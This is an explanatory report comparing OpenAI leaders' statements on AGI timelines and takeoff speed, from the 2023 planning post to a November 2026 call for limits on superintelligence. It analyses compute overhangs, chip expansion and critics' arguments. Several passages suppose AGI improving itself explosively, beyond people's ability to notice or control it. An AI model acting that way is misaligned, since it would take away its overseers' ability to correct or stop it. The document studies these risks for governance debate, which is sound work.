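# What OpenAI's leaders have said about AI takeoff, from the 2023 AGI planning post to "The Gentle Singularity"

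## What do "timelines" and "takeoff speed" mean, and which statements are compared?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether one will happen, how long it would last and how much anyone could control it. The length matters because people need time to notice what a new system does, fix it, and adapt laws and jobs. According to the essay *Redefining Fast Takeoff* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

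OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of the companies trying to build such systems, and its leaders have written about takeoff since early 2023. In February of that year, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought it safest for human-level AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. In June 2025 he wrote that the takeoff had started. On 30 November 2026 he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked for limits on how far AI should surpass people. Comparing these statements requires defining a few terms.

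### Timeline and takeoff

A timeline is the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Takeoff speed is the pace of progress from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans and more capable than AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023) defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", but OpenAI has used other definitions too, so a date for AGI means little unless the reader knows which definition it is based on.

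Altman treated timeline and takeoff speed as separate unknowns. In the passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that AGI might come soon or late, that the climb afterwards might be slow or fast, and that the possibilities form a "two-by-two matrix". With invented dates, the matrix looks like this:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
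|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | AGI in 2028, superintelligence in 2040 | AGI in 2028, superintelligence a few weeks later |
| **Long timeline** | AGI in 2060, superintelligence in 2072 | AGI in 2060, superintelligence a few weeks later |

Many at OpenAI judged the top left cell safest. "Slow takeoff" is easy to misread as a claim that AGI is far away. In the table, the world with a short timeline and a slow takeoff has superintelligence in 2040, twenty years before the world with a long timeline and a fast takeoff.

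A date for superintelligence alone therefore doesn't determine the takeoff speed. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from then would end in late 2032. That date would fit either AGI in 2025 followed by a seven-year takeoff or AGI in the autumn of 2032 followed by a takeoff of a few weeks.

### How slow is slow?

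Bostrom measured takeoff as the calendar time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. On that scale, the twelve-year takeoffs in the table are nearer to moderate than to slow. Altman's matrix has no middle column, so this report counts a takeoff of years or decades as slow and one of days to months as fast.

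Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed an economic measure. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. (AI Impacts also gives a gentler version, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.) Suppose output is 100 in 2030, 200 in 2034 and 400 in 2035. The four-year doubling comes first, so the takeoff is slow. If output instead rises from 100 to only 115 by 2034 and then doubles to 230 by 2035, the takeoff is fast.

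A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still very fast. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy recently. Christiano expected this kind of growth because, as he argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished version. Someone would therefore build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already transform the world.

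Much of Christiano's slow takeoff thus happens before AGI exists, while Bostrom measures takeoff only from the arrival of AGI. The same history can therefore be slow by one measure and fast by the other. If weak AI doubles world output over four years, and a laboratory then goes from AGI to superintelligence in a day, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test and fast by Bostrom's. If a laboratory instead improves its AGI privately for six years, then releases the result into an economy that doubles within twelve months, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test and moderate by Bostrom's. Output also depends on how readily firms adopt a technology and on what the law allows, so it can lag far behind AI capabilities. Altman's 2023 wording, which ran from "the initial AGI" to its more powerful successors, is closer to Bostrom's measure.

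### Smooth and slow are different things

People often describe a takeoff as continuous, meaning that capability rises without sudden jumps. A continuous takeoff can be slow or fast. If an index of AI capability took a year to double, and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, the first five doublings would take a little over 23 months and multiply the index by 32. The next five would multiply it by 32 again in about 22 days, with no break in the curve. Anyone who had watched the first 23 months and planned on the next 32-fold increase taking about as long would have only about three weeks.

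The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, also describes a fast takeoff as this kind of growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. For example, capabilities might double every month, then every week, then every day.

The usual explanation of why doubling times might shorten is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do part of the work of improving the next AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of building a new AI. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and an AGI, by definition, could do all of it.

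A compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for AI but that developers could use at once when a new method appears. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave the example of a ten-year halt in AGI research, during which chips would improve so much that an AGI might afterwards run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Altman's case for short timelines rests partly on avoiding an overhang, though others in the discussion used the term differently and doubted that short timelines would prevent an overhang.

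Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successively stronger systems so that the company and the public learn from each. In the 2023 post, OpenAI explained that it wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Altman and his colleagues had concluded that the best way to make the technology safe was to let many people use it, so that they got used to it and exposed its flaws early.

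### Four kinds of statement

When OpenAI's leaders write about takeoff, they may be predicting it, saying what kind they would prefer, reporting that it is under way, or promising to act. Evaluating each kind of statement requires different evidence.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and later events show whether it was right. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, Altman said that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them, according to *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Because it has a date, this forecast can be checked, although he said only that it "could" happen, and intellectual capacity has no agreed unit.

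A preference is a view about what would be best, and someone can hold one while expecting the opposite to happen. Altman wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. This was not a prediction that the transition would be gradual, so a sudden one would not prove him wrong. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) contains another preference.

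Descriptions are about the present, so a reader can test them on the day of publication. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) opens by saying that computers had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and "not much about the world changed". Altman's June 2025 statement that the takeoff has started is also a description, but it is harder to test because it depends on what counts as the start.

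In a commitment, OpenAI tells others what it will do, and only its conduct can confirm the statement. The 2023 post contains an unconditional commitment, that OpenAI would operate as if the risks of AGI were existential, and a conditional one, that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted.

When OpenAI recommends something to the whole industry, it states a preference about what everyone should do, and the recommendation binds OpenAI only where it has also undertaken to act alone. Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) reported that in November 2025 OpenAI recommended shared standards among the leading laboratories, public oversight in proportion to capability, and regular measurement of AI's effects. A sentence from November 2026 is harder to classify. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence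 Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI "would rather" go without superintelligence than obtain it by giving up human control over what comes next, and that the company called this a commitment every frontier laboratory should be willing to make. "Would rather" expresses a preference, but the sentence is a commitment to the extent that OpenAI would hold back even while a rival went ahead.

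### Substance and tone

A change between two statements is substantive if it alters what must be true, or what OpenAI must do, for the statement to hold. Any other change is a change in tone.

Suppose a laboratory writes, "Outside experts will test every model before we release it," and a year later, "Outside experts will test our models before release wherever practical." The tone is just as friendly, but the substance has changed, because a release without outside tests would break the first promise and might not break the second. Now suppose the laboratory writes, "We expect AI to outperform human scientists by 2035, and the prospect frightens us," and later, "We expect AI to outperform human scientists by 2035, and we can hardly wait." Only the tone has changed, because the same events would confirm or refute both forecasts and the laboratory promises nothing in either.

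The test is harder to apply when a company keeps its wording but changes what a word means. "AGI is near" becomes a different claim if the standard for AGI has changed. It is also harder to apply when a company stops mentioning a promise, because silence alone does not withdraw it. In that case, what the company did afterwards is better evidence than what it wrote.

### The documents

Four people wrote or signed most of the texts. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were among OpenAI's founders in 2015. Sutskever was chief scientist until he left in May 2024, and Jakub Pachocki succeeded him.

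Altman writes on OpenAI's website as chief executive, so readers can fairly hold the company to his words. The posts there include two from 2023, the text on AGI and a proposal by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever for governing superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted the proposal's emphasis on public oversight and its aim of sparing much weaker systems from similar standards. In 2026, Altman's *Our principles* described widespread flourishing as possible but not guaranteed. Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* followed, and The Decoder read it as a retreat from fully autonomous AI research by 2028. The posts also include one from 30 November 2026, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described as a request for AI laboratories to agree on limits, with safeguards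 required before each step up. It built on an essay Pachocki had published eight days earlier, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

Altman's personal blog is looser in style, and a promise made there has less formal standing, but he also speaks for OpenAI there. When he wrote in January 2025 that "we" were confident we knew how to build AGI, he meant OpenAI, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) treated his next essay on the blog as an account of the company's intentions. Speeches and interviews, such as Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, show what the leaders say when somebody else asks the questions, but their spoken wording deserves less weight than wording they had time to revise.

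| Date | Text | Author | Venue | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Altman | Company post | Preference for short timelines and a slow takeoff |
| May 2023 | *Governance of superintelligence* | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Company post | Proposal for coordination and public oversight |
| September 2024 | *The Intelligence Age* | Altman | Personal site | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" |
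| January 2025 | *Reflections* | Altman | Personal blog | Confidence about how to build AGI; a turn towards superintelligence |
| February 2025 | *Three Observations* | Altman | Personal blog | Ideas for spreading the benefits of AGI, among them a "compute budget" for everyone |
| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Altman | Personal blog | Claim that the takeoff has started and will feel manageable |
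| 6 November 2025 | *AI progress and recommendations* | OpenAI | Company post | Warning of catastrophic risk; shared standards for laboratories |
| February 2026 | Speech at the India AI Impact Summit | Altman | Speech | Early superintelligence possible within a couple of years |
| 26 April 2026 | *Our principles* | Altman | Company post | Hopes for widely shared gains, with no guarantee of them |
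| 8 June 2026 | *Built for broad benefit* | Altman and Pachocki | Company post | Call for an international body able to slow frontier development |
| September 2026 | Interview with Stratechery | Brockman | Interview | OpenAI's history, its new model Astra, and alignment |
| 22 November 2026 | Essay on measuring AI progress | Pachocki | Essay | Call for shared measures of progress and of the ability to monitor models |
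| 30 November 2026 | *People must remain in control of the future* | Altman, Brockman | Company post | Call for evolving limits on superintelligence relative to people |

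## What did OpenAI say about takeoff in February 2023?

Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on OpenAI's website on 24 February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT and less than three weeks before that of GPT-4. The post has an introduction on the promise and dangers of AGI, followed by parts on the short term (products, alignment research and public debate) and the long term (superintelligence). Altman wrote about takeoff in all three. In a footnote to the introduction, he said which kind of takeoff many of his colleagues thought safest, and in the long-term part he described how fast OpenAI expected the final stages of takeoff to be.

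### The footnote

The footnote belongs to a sentence in which Altman says that stopping AGI development forever is neither possible nor desirable, and that society and the developers have to get it right. The footnote therefore compares ways of building AGI with one another, not with leaving it unbuilt, so the "safest quadrant" of the matrix could still be dangerous.

Altman gives no probabilities for the four cells of the matrix. He writes that "many of us" think short timelines with a slow takeoff are safest. He usually writes "we think", "we believe" or "we expect", so the narrower wording suggests that some people at OpenAI disagreed or had no opinion. The sentence describes a preference held by part of the staff, not a forecast by OpenAI.

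The reasons behind the preference are easier to test, because they are claims about cause and effect. Altman gave three:

- Shorter timelines seem to make coordination easier.
- Shorter timelines probably leave less of a compute overhang, which makes a slow takeoff more likely.
- A slower takeoff gives people more time to find out from real systems how to make them safe, and more time to adapt.

Altman did not explain why coordination would be easier if AGI came soon, but the same footnote suggests a possible reason. He lists several "gifts", ways in which AI had turned out better than OpenAI once expected. One is that AGI seems to require huge amounts of computing power, so the world will know who is working on it. He may have thought that a handful of companies with enormous data centres could negotiate with one another more easily than hundreds of small groups that nobody can see. That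 advantage would disappear if chips became so cheap that small groups could build AGI.

The overhang argument gives someone who wants a slow takeoff a reason to want AGI soon as well. If developers reach AGI while they are already using nearly all the computing power they can buy, they can't build a much larger system until new chips and data centres are ready, which takes years. Critics have disputed both this argument and the one about coordination.

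### A slow start and a quick end

In the post's short-term section, Altman wrote on OpenAI's behalf that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. He argued that it would give people and governments time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and harms, adjust the economy and pass regulation, and that it would let them decide what they wanted while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI planned to bring this about through iterative deployment. Altman also expected powerful AI to make the world progress much faster, so "gradual" described how people would encounter the technology, and they might still have to adjust to very rapid change.

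Altman's forecasts about takeoff come in the long-term part of the post, where he called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", meaning that its arrival need not be a special event. He thought progress would probably continue from there, possibly at the past decade's rate for a long time. In that decade, the field had gone from programs that could label photographs to ChatGPT. Even at that rate, he added, the world could become extremely different and the risks could be extraordinary.

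He then considered AI that speeds up science, including AI research. He wrote that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. He added in parentheses that even if the transition starts slowly, OpenAI expected it to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages".

| What Altman wrote | Where | How he introduced it | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
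| Short timelines and a slow takeoff are safest | Footnote | "Many of us think" | Preference |
| A gradual transition is better than a sudden one | Short term | "We believe" | Preference |
| Powerful AI will make the world progress much faster | Short term | "We expect" | Forecast |
| Progress will continue beyond the first AGI, possibly at the past decade's rate | Long term | "We think it's likely" | Forecast |
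| AGI that speeds up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly | Long term | "It's possible" | Forecast of a possibility |
| The final stages will go pretty quickly | Long term | "We expect" | Forecast |

OpenAI preferred a slow takeoff but expected it to be fast at the end. It stated the expectation more firmly, as the company's own view ("we expect"), while attributing the preference for the safest quadrant only to some of its members ("many of us think").

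The two positions are compatible. Suppose AI becomes ten times more capable in the four years after AGI, and each later tenfold improvement takes half as long as the one before. Five such improvements would take seven years and nine months, which is a slow takeoff if slow means years. But AI would become a thousand times more capable in the first seven years, and a further hundred times more capable in the last nine months.

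In a takeoff that starts slowly and finishes quickly, nearly all of the extra time for learning comes early, when the systems are weakest. That time helps with the strongest systems only if the early lessons still apply to them, or if developers slow down near the end. Altman relied on more than short timelines for the dangerous last stretch. In the sentence after the forecast of a quick finish, he wrote that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe and that coordination among AGI developers to slow down "at critical junctures" would probably be important.

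He did not say how long the final stages might last or what marks their beginning. "Pretty quickly" could mean two years or two weeks, so it would be hard to show that the forecast was wrong.

### How Altman put it in interviews

Altman had used the matrix a month earlier, in January 2023, when an audience member at an event held by the newsletter StrictlyVC asked him how far away AGI was. According to the transcript *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)*, he answered that the transition would be blurrier and more gradual than people think, and that short timelines with a slow takeoff were both the safest world and "the world I think we're heading to".

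Altman's January statement was a forecast as well as a preference, so a sudden takeoff would have proved it wrong but would not contradict the February footnote. In January he was giving his own opinion in answer to a question, while in February he was writing for a company whose staff did not all agree, and he had outside reviewers. The difference therefore doesn't show that he changed his mind in those five weeks.

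The word "safest" puzzled one commenter on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a LessWrong post about the January conversation. The commenter could see why someone might call short timelines better, since AGI might cure diseases sooner, but not why they would be safer, and guessed that Altman was worried about China overtaking the West if AGI took too long. The footnote in the February post gave different reasons. The body of that post names an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence as a danger, but Altman did not use this as an argument for short timelines.

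Another commenter in that discussion estimated how long takeoff would last. They counted from the point when AI gave research a bigger boost than doubling the speed of human labour would, until somebody built a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy. They guessed two to eight years, and thought that plausible estimates ran from two months to twenty years. That whole range is compatible with what Altman wrote in February.

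Altman came closer to giving numbers himself in March, on the podcast of the computer scientist Lex Fridman. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Fridman raised the fear of an extremely fast takeoff, and Altman added the timescale, "like in days". Altman then said a takeoff might begin next year or in twenty years, and might last one year or ten (or one year or five, if Fridman preferred), and asked which of the four combinations Fridman thought safest. Fridman felt that starting now was safer, and Altman agreed.

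In this example, a one-year takeoff is fast and a five- or ten-year takeoff is slow. A reader who takes OpenAI's "slow takeoff" in Bostrom's sense will therefore imagine far more time than Altman seems to have had in mind. But he was improvising, and may have chosen the figures only to explain the matrix.

Altman then called slow takeoff with short timelines "the most likely good world", which is a weaker claim than the one he made in January. If the chance of a good outcome were 30%, and two thirds of that chance lay in worlds with short timelines and a slow takeoff, those would be the most likely good worlds but would have a probability of only 20%. Altman said that he was very afraid of fast takeoffs, and that a slow takeoff is harder to get if timelines are long.

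He also said that OpenAI was optimising itself to have the greatest possible impact in that world and trying to push events towards it. He acknowledged that other outcomes were possible, but said the company's decisions leaned towards this one. This is a larger claim than the one in the footnote, which gave the safest quadrant as the opinion of many people at the company, not as the basis of its strategy. Concentrating on the world where its work is most likely to help can make sense, but it will leave OpenAI less prepared for the fast takeoffs that its chief executive says he fears.

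### The reviewers

Altman thanked ten people for reviewing drafts of the post. Several had spent years working on the risks of advanced AI. Paul Christiano, whose economic test for a slow takeoff is described above, had left OpenAI to run his own alignment organisation. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers had long warned of a sudden takeoff. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board. The others were Jack Clark of Anthropic, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith of Microsoft, Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb.

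Soares reviewed Altman's draft and made clear to readers that his review was not an endorsement. He published his notes as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023), with the draft and the final text side by side. He had hoped to start a discussion but did not get one. In his view, Altman rephrased or deleted sentences to fit more people's views of AI but did not change his position on the main disagreements.

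The comparison supports this, at least on takeoff. The sentences about the continuum of intelligence, the quick final stages and the safety of a slower takeoff are the same in the draft and the published post. Soares, one of the people most worried about a sudden takeoff, agreed with the first two, marking each "+1".

They disagreed about what to do. Soares doubted that releasing products step by step would smooth out the sharp changes he expected. He wrote that the plan he had heard for slowing a takeoff was to "do continuous deployment and hope to learn something", and he did not think this would do much against a "foom", slang for an explosively fast takeoff. For example, OpenAI might release a better model every six months for three years, and then an AGI in its data centre might improve itself a thousandfold in a month. The releases would have given the public six chances to practise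 on weaker systems, but they would not have slowed the AGI's improvement.

Altman would presumably answer that the practice is what counts. He told Fridman that the only way he knew to solve a problem like this was to iterate, learn early, and limit the number of situations in which people have only one chance. He also thought that much of the early work on AI safety, which researchers did before they believed in deep learning, had not been updated to reflect what the field had since learned. The two men disagreed about whether lessons from weak systems carry over to much stronger ones, and in 2023 there was no AGI to settle the question.

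Altman did change other sentences, some substantively. In the draft, OpenAI would release weaker systems to "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right. In the final post, it would do so to "minimize" such situations, which allows that some will remain. Soares had commented that releasing weak systems would not prevent the one-chance problems he foresaw. Altman also added that progress on safety should grow relative to progress on capabilities. Soares had complained that capabilities were running far ahead.

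Altman's draft said that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. Soares found this too vague to understand and asked for more detail. In the final version, OpenAI would significantly change its plans "around continuous deployment". This is more specific about what would change, but it narrows the promise, because a company can stop releasing models and keep training them. The final version is just as vague about when the change would happen.

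### The first public reactions

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was troubled by the same vagueness. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he compared his reaction to OpenAI's post to how an environmentalist might react to a hypothetical statement from ExxonMobil. In the statement, the company has consulted leading environmentalists and promises to do everything they want in the future, when climate change becomes a real threat. The environmentalist would be pleased, but would wonder whether climate change was already a threat, whether anyone would notice when it became one, and whether the company planned to keep pumping oil until then.

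He conceded that the comparison is unfair in one respect. Every fraction of a degree of warming does some harm, whereas an AI system might be harmless until it reaches a certain level, so a company could reasonably move fast now and carefully later. But he argued that building even harmless chatbots leaves less time for alignment research. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, he wrote, which would cut that time from twenty years to eight. He thought they had probably overreacted, but his objection holds if timelines shorten at all. OpenAI had described short timelines as part of the safest outcome.

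Alexander also argued that OpenAI's behaviour did not match its case for gradual change. A company trying to let society adjust, he argued, would release one system, wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, had helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. He wrote that OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it did not do years of research in secret and release everything at once. This criticism is hard to answer from OpenAI's post, which gives reasons for moving in steps but no standard for how long each step should last.

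In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter suspected that the argument for short timelines was a rationalisation of what Altman wanted to do anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, because the conclusion suited a company that was already moving quickly, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. The commenter did not find the argument absurd, and was glad that the head of a leading laboratory had set out his view of the world and publicly acknowledged that AI might destroy humanity. The commenter thought such statements were easy to make, but better than silence.

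Others in that discussion argued about whether OpenAI was taking a fast takeoff seriously enough. One thought Altman was ignoring the possibility that an AGI might enter a fast takeoff for internal reasons nobody understood. Another replied that this scenario was implausible and that a company may concentrate on the dangers it considers most likely. A third put the probability of a fast takeoff at 1% to 5% and wanted most of the effort to go into the slow case. None of them discussed the forecast that even a slow transition would end quickly, although it makes the choice between fast and slow takeoff less clear.

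Alexander, too, ended by welcoming the post. He thought critics should thank OpenAI, help it turn its statements into firm commitments and hold it to them. As a next step, he suggested that the company specify in advance which events would make it change course, so that it could not change the criteria later. He left himself a reminder to check on 1 March 2024 whether anything had come of it.

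## Do short timelines make for a slower takeoff?

Altman's footnote packs the case for early AGI into one sentence and leaves out a step. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A slower takeoff is safer, because people have more time to study powerful systems and adapt to them.
2. If AGI comes soon, it will probably meet a smaller compute overhang, and a smaller overhang makes for a slower takeoff.
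3. If AGI comes soon, fewer developers will be close to it, and they will find it easier to agree to slow down.
4. The time gained during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it.

The conclusion is that the world is safer if AGI comes soon.

Altman's conclusion depends on the premise about the value of time, which he did not write down. In the matrix with invented dates, both slow takeoffs last twelve years, but the long timeline leaves 32 more years to prepare. Unless coordination is much harder in 2060 than in 2028, the later date is better. So the overhang is a reason to think that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early, but not a reason to prefer an early slow takeoff to a late one. Anyone who hurries AGI to make a slow takeoff more likely gives up years before AGI in the hope of getting some back afterwards.

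Suppose hurrying brings AGI in five years, followed by a six-year takeoff, while waiting brings it in fifteen years, followed by a two-year takeoff. Hurrying leaves ten fewer years to prepare before AGI but makes takeoff four years longer. It is worthwhile only if a year during takeoff does at least as much for safety as two and a half years before AGI.

Short timelines may make for a slower takeoff, and a year during takeoff may be more useful for safety than a year before it. During a takeoff, researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones and use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Governments also tend to regulate what they can already see. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander gave the example of 1970s industrial robot arms, which would have taught an alignment researcher nothing useful. Some people who accept the argument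 guess that a year during takeoff is worth ten before it, but nobody has measured the ratio.

### How an overhang speeds up a takeoff

Suppose the most computing power anyone can buy for a single training run is 100 units, and that this maximum doubles every year. If a laboratory finds the method for AGI when the largest run uses 1 unit, anyone who can pay for it can scale up a hundredfold at once. If the largest run already uses 50 units, they can only double it at once, and a hundredfold increase has to wait about five years and eight months, until the maximum has grown fiftyfold.

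The example shows why a small overhang slows a takeoff, but it doesn't show that reaching AGI early makes the overhang small. Whether it does depends on what is holding AGI back.

If developers lack the right idea, chips accumulate while they look for it. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, the same budget buys 256 times as much after twenty years, and whoever finds the idea then can use all of it. Finding the idea early would leave less computing power to apply to it at once.

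If developers already know how to build AGI and lack only the chips, somebody will build it about as soon as a large enough training run becomes affordable. Whether that happens in 2028 or 2060, the run will use most of the compute that money can buy, so the overhang will be small and hurrying won't shrink it.

Alexander's version of the argument applies when ideas are scarce. He imagined one AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably handle, and another with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not. The aim is to spend as long as possible between the two. If researchers have already found the easy improvements in method, an AI at the lower level can get much further only with more computers, which are slow to buy and hard to hide. If they have neglected the easy improvements, the AI might find them itself and improve quickly without anyone noticing. This argument supports doing a lot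 of AI research early, but not building more chips.

The history of the field gives the argument some support, because the unused share of computing power shrinks when use grows faster than supply. In February 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that the computing power used to train AI models had grown roughly a hundred-millionfold since 2010, which works out to a factor of about 3.7 a year. He added that supply had not kept up with demand, and quoted Elon Musk's May 2023 remark that AI chips were "considerably harder to get than drugs".

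Yet the unused share in 2023 was probably still large if it includes computing power nobody had yet paid for. Alexander gave $100 million as an example of a big investment and thought it would take a while to raise $1 billion for the next one. The largest technology companies could have paid $1 billion out of their existing income. If AGI had needed only a $100 million training run, they could have funded one many times larger as soon as they were convinced and could get the chips. There would have been a large overhang of money if AGI had come early, even though chips were scarce.

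The same reasoning underlies the objection that a pause in AI research would leave an overhang. But governments could also slow chip production. A few companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them, so chip factories may be easier to restrain than software. The overhang objection is therefore weaker against pausing both research and chip production than against pausing research alone.

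### Early products bring in more chips

A successful AI product increases the supply of computing power, whereas the simple version of the argument assumes that developers use up a fixed stock. ChatGPT's success convinced investors that AI would be profitable, and the shortage that followed gave chipmakers a reason to expand. Nvidia, which Lovely says had about 88% of the market for graphics chips, passed $1 trillion in market value in the summer of 2023.

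In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes a similar loop as company strategy. She writes that better models make better products possible, which bring more demand and use, and what OpenAI learns from them helps it improve the whole system again. An earlier start gives this loop more time to run before AGI arrives, and by then the world may own far more AI chips than it would have if the products had come later.

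Altman could reply that developers use these chips as soon as they arrive, so the stock grows without leaving an overhang. This is a good reply if only idle chips count as an overhang, but most of the chips may be busy serving customers. Suppose a company owns 100 units and uses 10 for its largest training run and 90 to answer users' questions. If it discovers how to build AGI, it can turn away its customers and make the next run ten times larger without waiting for new chips, though it would lose revenue.

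Specialised hardware makes such a switch harder. OpenAI's first in-house chip, Jalapeño, is designed to run finished models rather than train new ones, and a chip built around one type of model may work poorly for a new type. Jalapeño could still run many copies of an AGI that resembled the models it was built for. Lovely noted that some AI safety advocates fear large numbers of merely human-level systems, even if none improves itself.

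Another problem with AGI arriving in the middle of a boom is that training runs would still be growing quickly. If AGI came while the largest runs were growing by a factor of 3.7 a year, they would be a hundred times larger three and a half years later. If it came after spending had levelled off, and growth depended only on chips that doubled in performance every two years, the same increase would take more than thirteen years. AGI that arrives after the boom could therefore have a slower takeoff, provided that developers were by then using most of the world's AI chips.

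Even so, three and a half years is much longer than the weeks or months in which developers might use up a hundredfold overhang. Someone who fears a takeoff of days would gladly accept the boom, but someone who wants a decade to adapt would not.

### The seven-trillion-dollar chip plan

About a year after the footnote, Altman's own plans tested the argument. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to expand the world's capacity to make chips and power AI. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars to Reshape Business of Chips* relayed a cost of several trillion dollars, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman seeks $7 trillion for new AI chips* gave a range of $5 trillion to $7 trillion. For comparison, Microsoft, then the most valuable company in America, had recently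 reached a market value of $3.1 trillion, according to Fortune (2024).

Neither Altman nor OpenAI confirmed the report, so the sum is uncertain. The direction of the plan is much better established, because Altman announced it himself. The day before the report, he posted that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centres than people were planning to build, and that OpenAI would try to help. In the post, reproduced in The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet*, he gave economic competitiveness as the reason and did not mention takeoff. *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reports that a few days later he told critics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why the effort would fail.

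Lovely saw a contradiction, because he read the footnote as relying on a shortage of chips to slow progress after AGI, and Altman now wanted to end that shortage. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on equipment for making semiconductors.

Lovely also anticipated the defence that work on capabilities helps safety. The 2023 post had called it a false dichotomy to discuss the two separately, since OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. A new training method may teach researchers something about how AI systems work, but Lovely answered that cheaper chips speed everything up without adding to anyone's understanding.

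Suppose again that AGI needs 50 units and that money could buy 100. Discovering the method then allows a twofold jump. If a chip programme has raised the maximum to 1,000 units by the time somebody discovers it, the jump is twentyfold. So extra chips make the takeoff faster when ideas are scarce, as Lovely argued.

If chips are the scarce input, the programme mainly makes AGI arrive sooner and doesn't necessarily leave a larger overhang. But then the overhang would have been small anyway, and Altman's reason for wanting AGI early no longer applies. The overhang argument doesn't favour building more chips under either assumption.

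Some people defended the plan in online debate by arguing that factories take years to build, so the supply of chips would rise gradually. Every new chip would go straight into AI, they said, and developers would learn from each increase. This argument addresses the fear of a sudden surge in chips, but gradual growth doesn't change how much computing power would be available when somebody finds a much better method.

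Altman may have had good reasons for the plan that had nothing to do with takeoff. He might also have thought that others would build the chips if he did not. Lovely showed only that Altman was pursuing a policy that, by his own published reasoning, would make a slow takeoff less likely. Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be good to hear that from him.

Nobody raised $7 trillion, but the building went ahead. Lovely later estimated that OpenAI secured deals for computing power worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025, about a fifth of the sum that had sounded absurd in 2024.

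### Better methods on the same chips

A shortage of chips slows a takeoff only if developers need more chips to make progress. A method that needs a tenth of the computing power has the same effect as ten times as many chips, and nothing has to be built. In the example where AGI arrives at 50 units out of 100, such a method raises the possible increase in effective computing power from twofold to twentyfold.

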